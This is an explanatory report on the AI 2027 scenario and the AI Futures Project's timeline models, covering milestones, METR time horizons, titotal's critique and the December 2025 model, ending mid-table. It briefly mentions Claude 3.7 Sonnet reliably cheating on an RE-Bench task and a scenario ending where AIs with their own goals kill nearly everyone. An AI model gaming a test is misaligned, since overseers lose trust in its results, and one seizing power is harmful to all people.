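# The AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027 and its revised AI timelines

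## The AI 2027 scenario, its authors and the terms they forecast in

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop from 2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in the United States, published it on April 3, 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027, and then the rest of the company's research. By the end of that year, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors have since checked the story against events, and in February 2026 they estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Their own forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

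### The authors

The scenario has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was a governance researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2024. His reputation as a forecaster rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits that earlier piece with foreseeing export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and concedes that it got many things wrong. Eli Lifland ranks at or near the top of the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student at the time, works on AI chips. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large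 individual donor as its main funders.

Lifland told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Larsen joined around mid-2024. Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander, a part-time volunteer, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

### The story and its numbers

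The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They impress in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents already save some programmers hours or days. In late 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters in the world, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. It trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research, and then uses each model to build the next one faster. In early 2027, OpenBrain's models come close to fully automating coding, and China steals a copy. Full automation of coding arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December.

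The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI systems with their own goals kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans fare better. The grading has covered only the events of 2025 and 2026, which come before the split.

Anyone can grade that opening because the authors tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". They attached dates and figures to the story, some in the text and some in a panel beside it. The table lists some of them, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

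| Quantity | Value in the scenario | When |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real open-source software | 85% | mid-2025 |
| Valuation of the leading AI company | $500 billion | June 2025 |
| | $2.5 trillion | 2026 |
| Its annualized revenue | $18 billion | 2025 |
| | $55 billion | 2026 |
| Computation used to train Agent-1 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times GPT-4's | late 2025 |
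| Speed-up of algorithmic research from AI | 1.5x | early 2026 |
| | 1.9x | end of 2026 |

A missed detail in the story should count for less in a grade than a missed trend. Lifland told Filan that on the main points, such as the timeline and the degree of government involvement, the team wrote down roughly what it thought most likely. It then added details that it considered individually improbable, because a concrete story needs them.

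### The milestones

The authors mostly avoid the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), since people define it in different ways, and forecast more precise milestones. From easiest to hardest, the main ones are these:

| Milestone | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Main coding milestone since December 2025 |
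| Superhuman coder (SC) | An AI does any coding task of the company's best engineer, much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Main coding milestone in April 2025; reached in March 2027 in the scenario |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Reached in August 2027 in the scenario, under a stricter definition |
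| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | What "AGI" means in the authors' charts |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | An AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Reached in December 2027 in the scenario |

AC replaced SC and is less demanding. SC, as defined by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. AC, as defined in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), requires that AIs using 5% of the computing power, without any human coders, keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without any AI.

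The AC milestone compares AIs alone with humans alone, so a company could reach it and still find its engineers well worth paying. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described SC as somewhat stronger than AC. Anyone who compares an old SC date with a newer AC date will therefore underestimate how far the forecast slipped, because AC is easier to reach.

The definition of SAR also changed. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement, required an AI that does the job of the best human researcher, again 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. The December 2025 definition drops those multiples. It requires full automation of coding, plus research taste equal to that of a staff made up entirely of top researchers. Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

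The last two milestones, TED-AI and ASI, extend beyond AI research. A system passes the practical test for TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. For ASI, the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The authors call the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence the takeoff, which lasts nine months in the scenario.

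### Why "2027" was not the authors' median

Forecasts of this kind spread probability over many years, and a single date can summarize them in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 42% covering later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. But the chances through the end of 2028 add up to only 48%, so the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, falls in early 2029. The median tends to be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

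The authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and moved back a year before publication. The team kept the story's dates, partly because 2027 was still his mode and partly because changing them all would have been a nuisance. Alexander explained this at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors' medians at publication therefore implied a somewhat slower world than the one they depicted, and progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace does not by itself refute what they believed. Several newspapers later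 missed the distinction and compared the old mode with a new median.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the forecasting relies on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests advanced AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on them. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

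The easiest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. People took 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules only from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for graphics chips that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. To those results the researchers fit a curve for the chance of success, p:

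p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which predicted success is 80%, which with natural logarithms is h × e^(−1.39/β). For example, a hypothetical model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a predicted success rate of 20% on ten-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

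The measure appealed to forecasters because of its trend over time. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Lifland and Jurkovic adopted the measure for their forecasts but added the condition that the AI must do the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the AI usually finishes such a task much faster than a person would. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to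 the code. On METR's own internal software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that software.

The error bars are also wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The 80% figure isn't an independent check, because it is calculated from the same two-parameter curve. METR has since enlarged the suite, to about 230 tasks according to METR (2026), a note on its statistical model, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend's slope more than any one model's position on it, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts all the models together.

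### Uplift and effective compute

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. Coding uplift is the speedup in programming, and AI software R&D uplift is the speedup in algorithmic research as a whole. The authors, who first called the second term the progress multiplier, define it by comparing the pace of algorithmic progress with and without AI at roughly fixed computing power. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the algorithmic progress it now makes in one week, its AI software R&D uplift is 5x.

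The research speedup is normally much smaller than the coding speedup, because researchers spend only part of their time on code. They also decide what to try, wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and work out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster. They got there by asking what a company could do if writing code took almost no time. It could concentrate its chips on one urgent project at a time (1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2x to 2x) and test more variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x). Multiplying these factors, with a small deduction because identical AIs share blind spots, gave 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x. They acknowledged that every factor was a judgment.

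A later calculation by Kwa (2026), writing for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas), a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI coding does not supply. To account for this, Kwa raised 2.8 to the power of about 0.55, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the exponent on labor, and got a factor of roughly 1.8 for research as a whole.

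The first number is the least reliable. AI may write longer code for the same function, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's central guess for the researchers' uplift is nearer 2.5x than 2.8x. With the same exponent, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computation, and better methods now get the same result from a third as much, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Lifland told Filan that the team plots the time horizon against the logarithm of effective compute rather than against time. A chip shortage therefore delays the forecast dates, and uplift from AI brings them forward.

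## The April 2025 models and the longer forecasts that followed

Lifland and Jurkovic published two models alongside the scenario that estimate when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend until AIs can handle long enough tasks. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from a test of AI research skills and adds time for what the test leaves out. In both, forecasters give a range for each input, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates.

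Outsiders soon found mistakes in the models. By December 2025, corrections had moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The authors' own forecasts for AGI also moved later, partly because of those corrections and partly because of what they saw AI do in 2025.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

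The first model needs a starting point, a finishing point and a speed. Lifland and Jurkovic chose these values:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% time horizon | 15 minutes | none, a fixed value |
| Horizon needed for SC (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed for SC (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
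| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The horizons are measured in working time, counting 2,000 hours as a year. The 15-minute horizon is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 3.5 months for 2024 onward, which was based on few models.

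Nobody could measure the time horizon SC would need, and the two forecasters' median estimates differ by a factor of 80. Lifland thought SC would have to manage six-month projects, as measured by how long a company's best people take to do real work. He raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks and its way of timing people.

The forecasters also had to estimate how likely the doubling time was to change. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic gave these three cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

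The model also includes AI speeding up AI research before SC arrives. It measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, with half coming from algorithms and half from computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, by about 1.1x at the start and by 8.5x (Lifland) or 5.5x (Jurkovic) when SC arrives. At 8.5x, overall progress would run at (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75 times the 2024 pace. So even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

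### Why a superexponential trend has an end date

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it. The first n doublings then take

T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months.

When d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, that limit is 45 months, and the time horizon passes every finite length before then.

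| Doublings from 15 minutes | 80% time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 months | 43.1 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The 45 months, counted from April 2025, end in January 2029, and research speed-ups bring that date forward. The required horizon affects the superexponential case much less than the exponential one. Moving from Jurkovic's horizon to Lifland's adds less than 8 months to the first, compared with 28 months to the second.

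### Benchmarks and gaps

The second model begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering whose tasks include writing scripts to train models. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one that models could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI score was about 0.6. The forecasters treated the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human.

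The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming that scores would level off near 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. The simulation used the forecasters' own dates instead of the curve's. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still falls short of SC, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and easy to score. The model therefore adds a series of gaps, each measured in months at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, whose professional forecasters supplied separate estimates, expected most of them to take longer:

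| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects with 80% reliability | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Make changes across files totaling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 2 |
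| Specialization | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Reach SC | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. Most of these figures are guesses. For feedback loops, Lifland estimated that losing intermediate feedback would add 1 to 18 months, multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real work is vaguer still, and then took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier steps would have closed part of the gap. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to him.

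The resulting forecasts for SC were as follows, with 80% ranges in parentheses:

| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

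Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and his all-things-considered median was later than either model's. He thought whatever the models left out was more likely to delay SC than to hasten it.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. The limit T/(1 − d) does not include the starting horizon, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether today's AIs have a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. To titotal, this showed that the early dates came from the choice of curve, and that the authors had given little reason for that choice.

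Lifland accepted the arithmetic but thought the test was unfair. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, then a far weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. That answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends heavily on d, which the data barely constrain. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 64 months for d = 0.93, 45 months for d = 0.9 and 15 months for d = 0.7.

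Lifland's own intuitions cover that entire range. He estimated how much easier each doubling gets as tasks get longer, without first checking what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing the step in weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 0.7. He did not consider this strong evidence, but there was little other evidence.

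The AI Futures Project defended the general shape of the curve with two arguments. One is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made a similar argument. The argument works because the measure is relative to humans, so the AI only has to do whatever people can do, given enough time. But it shows only that growth must speed up eventually, possibly well after the years the model covered. The AI Futures Project conceded that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, though it thought an earlier speed-up was more likely.

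The other argument is that long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and an AI that improves at these skills improves at many tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on scattered pieces of knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Lifland expected the effect to become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months.

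He also said it would be evidence for his view if METR's fitted curves became flatter as AIs improved, because success would then fall off less steeply on longer tasks. In August 2026 he told Filan on AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. He called the shape of the superexponential and the horizon needed for full automation of coding the method's two big limitations. Even so, the authors had concluded in December 2025 that their original 45% for superexponential growth was too low.

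titotal also ran the model backward, a test known as backcasting, and found that it fitted the past badly. Its research speed-up fell below 1x, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. The authors traced this to a bug. Halfway to SC, the code set the speed-up at the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06x. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87x. Fixing that one formula delayed the median by nine months.

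With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons much better, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse. The authors attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run this test before publication. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from it, because the past trend consists of a few noisy points from three different sets of tasks.

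Another complaint concerned a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons. The graph was labeled as making each doubling 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and titotal found that the curve had not come from the model. The authors agreed that they should have used a real model run or labeled the graph more clearly. They later found that a coding error had made the curve climb too steeply in 2025, which complicates the grading of that prediction.

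Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI models that landed on this curve as early support for the forecast. The authors replied that the forecasting model's central path was lower than the curve in 2025, so the same results would have looked even more favorable against it. That is a fair reply about the speed of progress, but they acknowledged that the results gave little evidence about whether growth was superexponential, which was the disputed point.

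Titotal objected that the simulation in the benchmarks and gaps model never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The authors defended their use of judgment but largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and they left it out of the model that replaced both April models in December 2025.

Another reviewer, Peter Johnson, had prompted an update in May 2025 that moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change in that update was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which moved the median by 13 months. The authors paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. With every correction included, the model's probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

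Lifland and titotal never agreed on what such a model is good for. titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theory nor a good record against data. Lifland replied that they cannot avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on how soon AI will change the profession, and in his view a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. He and his co-authors did add a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Correcting one formula moved the model's median by nine months, so the model can show that an early date is possible but is not much help in working out which year is most likely.

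### METR's trial with experienced programmers

While that argument was going on, METR tested how much AI was helping programmers in practice. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

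The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

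Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many of those were particular to the setting, where people who knew their code very well worked to high standards. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, or researchers at AI companies, whose work differs from maintaining mature software. It does show that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. That matters for forecasts of AI-driven research because estimates of the current speed-up often rely on what programmers report.

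METR ran a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. The design also no longer worked well, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Pay had dropped to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

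METR considered its estimates too low because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the smaller of the two follow-up estimates, as roughly a lower bound on current coding uplift. His own estimate was 2x.

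### How the authors' forecasts moved in 2025

The AI Futures Project gives these medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", the slowing of people's work by AI tools, which METR's trial had just found. He did not say how much each contributed. In November he moved his median by another two years because of early results from the replacement model. Much of his revision thus came from better calculations rather than new evidence about AI.

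Kokotajlo's revision had more to do with the pace of events. In August he discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, recommended Greenblatt's analysis, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and said he agreed with its direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the analysis after OpenAI released GPT-5.

Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Despite this faster progress, he moved his forecast later because at the start of the year he had thought a much larger jump plausible, with 50% horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. The 2025 figures were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the old rate.

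He expected the length of tasks that AIs could complete to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, it would take another four years for AIs to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks, and he thought full automation of AI research would take longer still. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

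Kokotajlo still expected faster progress than Greenblatt did. According to Redwood Research, Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that, before AIs reached month-long tasks, superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt gave this a 10% to 15% chance. Greenblatt also expected a longer wait, with a median of about two years, between success on month-long benchmark tasks and full automation of research engineering.

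By early December, the authors' median for the current doubling time had lengthened from 4.5 months to 5.5 to 6 months. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which the AI Futures Project calculated implied a doubling time of about seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said this result was not the main reason for the change.

### The dispute over the title

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote publicly that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". People also disputed that month whether the scenario should still be called *AI 2027*. By then the authors' median forecasts were three to eight years later than the year in the title.

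The authors kept the name AI 2027. On November 22 they added a note to the website about the difference between their modal year and their medians. They still considered 2027 plausible for AGI, though less likely than before. The note is accurate, but only people who open the website will see it. Anyone who knows the scenario only by its title will reasonably assume that its authors expected AGI in 2027.

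## The AI Futures Model of December 2025 and the January 2026 clarification

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two April models, one for the years before full automation of coding and one for the years after, with the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates the whole path from current coding agents to superintelligence. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April work had. In January 2026, several news outlets misread the model and reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back to 2034. The team published a correction on January 27.

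The simulation has three stages. The first, in which AI takes over coding, ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The second, in which AI catches up with the best humans in research taste, ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI does all the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. The same equations apply throughout, but different terms matter most at different times.

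### How much effective compute an Automated Coder needs

The model measures AI capability as effective compute. Earlier forecasters had estimated how much of it AGI would need by comparison with the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report took this approach and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project thought that by 2025 benchmark trends were better evidence, and used METR's time horizons. In a reply to comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, the team described the procedure:

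1. Take METR's trend of time horizon against release date.
2. Run the model with human researchers only, to estimate how effective compute grew over the same dates. This gives a trend of time horizon against effective compute.
3. Extend that trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an AC needs, and read off the effective compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve must reach 100% at that amount of effective compute and must also match the estimated coding uplift of current AI.

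The time horizon has no other use in the model. The team wanted to estimate the requirement in other ways too, but ran out of time before the launch.

### How labor, computing power and taste combine

Kwa visited the team and then wrote out the model's main equations in a comment on the LessWrong version. They start with coding labor. Coding consists of many tasks, and AI contributes nothing to a task until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires. From then on, AI gets steadily more productive at it. If Gᵢ is the combined human and AI labor on task i, total coding labor is

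L = (average of Gᵢ⁻² over all tasks)^(−1/2).

The exponent of −2 means that extra work on one task hardly makes up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI does half the tasks almost instantly, and the human coders all move to the other half, where each task gets twice as much labor. Total coding labor becomes (0.5 × 2⁻²)^(−1/2), or about 2.8 times what it was. It can't go higher until AI can do some of the remaining tasks.

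Adding coders is also less useful than making the same coders faster, because people working in parallel have to coordinate. The model therefore takes roughly the square root of coding labor, so 2.8 times the labor gives a speedup of about 1.7x.

Researchers also need chips to run their experiments. If P is coding labor after the square root, and K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65 (again for diminishing returns), the rate at which a company gets through experiments is

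X = (αKʳ + (1 − α)Pʳ)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.155.

Here α is the weight on computing power. Because r is negative, X has a ceiling if only one of the inputs grows. For example, if α were 0.7 and both inputs started at 1, a hundred times as much coding labor would make P ten times larger but raise X only to 1.8. With unlimited coding labor, X would level off at about 10. The ceiling's height is one of the model's least certain numbers. The team's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2x to 201x.

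Research taste, T, is the value a company gets from each experiment. The model sets it at 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies it by about 1.5. An AI's taste, measured in standard deviations, rises with the logarithm of effective compute. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. This average therefore rises slowly while AIs displace the weakest researchers, then much faster once they surpass nearly everyone.

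Research effort is R = T × X, and software efficiency, S, grows at the rate R/S^β. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β were 0.5, a company whose software became four times as efficient would need twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. Effective compute is S multiplied by training compute. It determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is, and the cycle starts again.

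### When the feedback becomes explosive

Coding matters less after the AC stage, because a company with almost unlimited coding labor is still short of chips for experiments. The pace of AI progress then depends mainly on research taste. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, while coding labor and computing power stay fixed. Taste (T) is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, each improvement comes faster than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

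Under Lifland's settings, it had a 38% chance. With his median values, each doubling of AI software R&D uplift would take 20% longer than the last if only AI's research taste were improving. In the takeoff model published with the scenario, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and only 17% of the new simulations were that aggressive. The team attributed most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which it based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

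AI can still reach superintelligence without such a singularity if the supply of chips keeps growing. According to Kwa's summary, the middle simulation with Lifland's settings takes five years to go from AC to superintelligence, compared with nine months in the scenario. Simulations with early dates tend to have faster takeoffs. Kokotajlo doubted this link because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power.

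### The inputs that matter most for the date

Kwa counted 33 parameters in the model, but a few largely determine when AC arrives. One is the current doubling time of the time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both forecasters used 5.5 months until April, when they shortened it.

They disagreed much more about the horizon that counts as AC. Kokotajlo chose three years of working time at 80% reliability, a figure he also lowered in April, and Lifland chose 125 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at a constant 5.5 months per doubling. In April 2025 Lifland had used ten years for a superhuman coder (SC), which is a harder milestone than AC. His requirement for the easier milestone was about twelve times as long, which suggests that nobody has a firm basis for this number.

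The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 for AC. When he changed only the growth, making it exponential in effective compute, the date moved to 2034. With exponential growth and a four-month doubling time, roughly the recent pace, it was 2030. Kwa ran the same kind of test in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and reported that the factor for how much easier each doubling gets could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049. This is the factor titotal had criticized in the April models, and the data still barely constrained it.

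The growth of computing power and staff mainly affects the later dates. The model assumes both will grow more slowly in the 2030s, as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money and recruits. Kwa's simpler model makes roughly the same assumptions about computing power after 2030, with growth slowing from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x a year in 2058. If AC doesn't arrive in the next few years, each further step towards it takes longer, which gives the forecast a long tail. Lifland's settings produced a 10% chance that AC would arrive after 2062.

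### Why the dates moved later

To explain the delay, the AI Futures Project compared dates for SC, using Lifland's median value for every parameter. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. The team broke down the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
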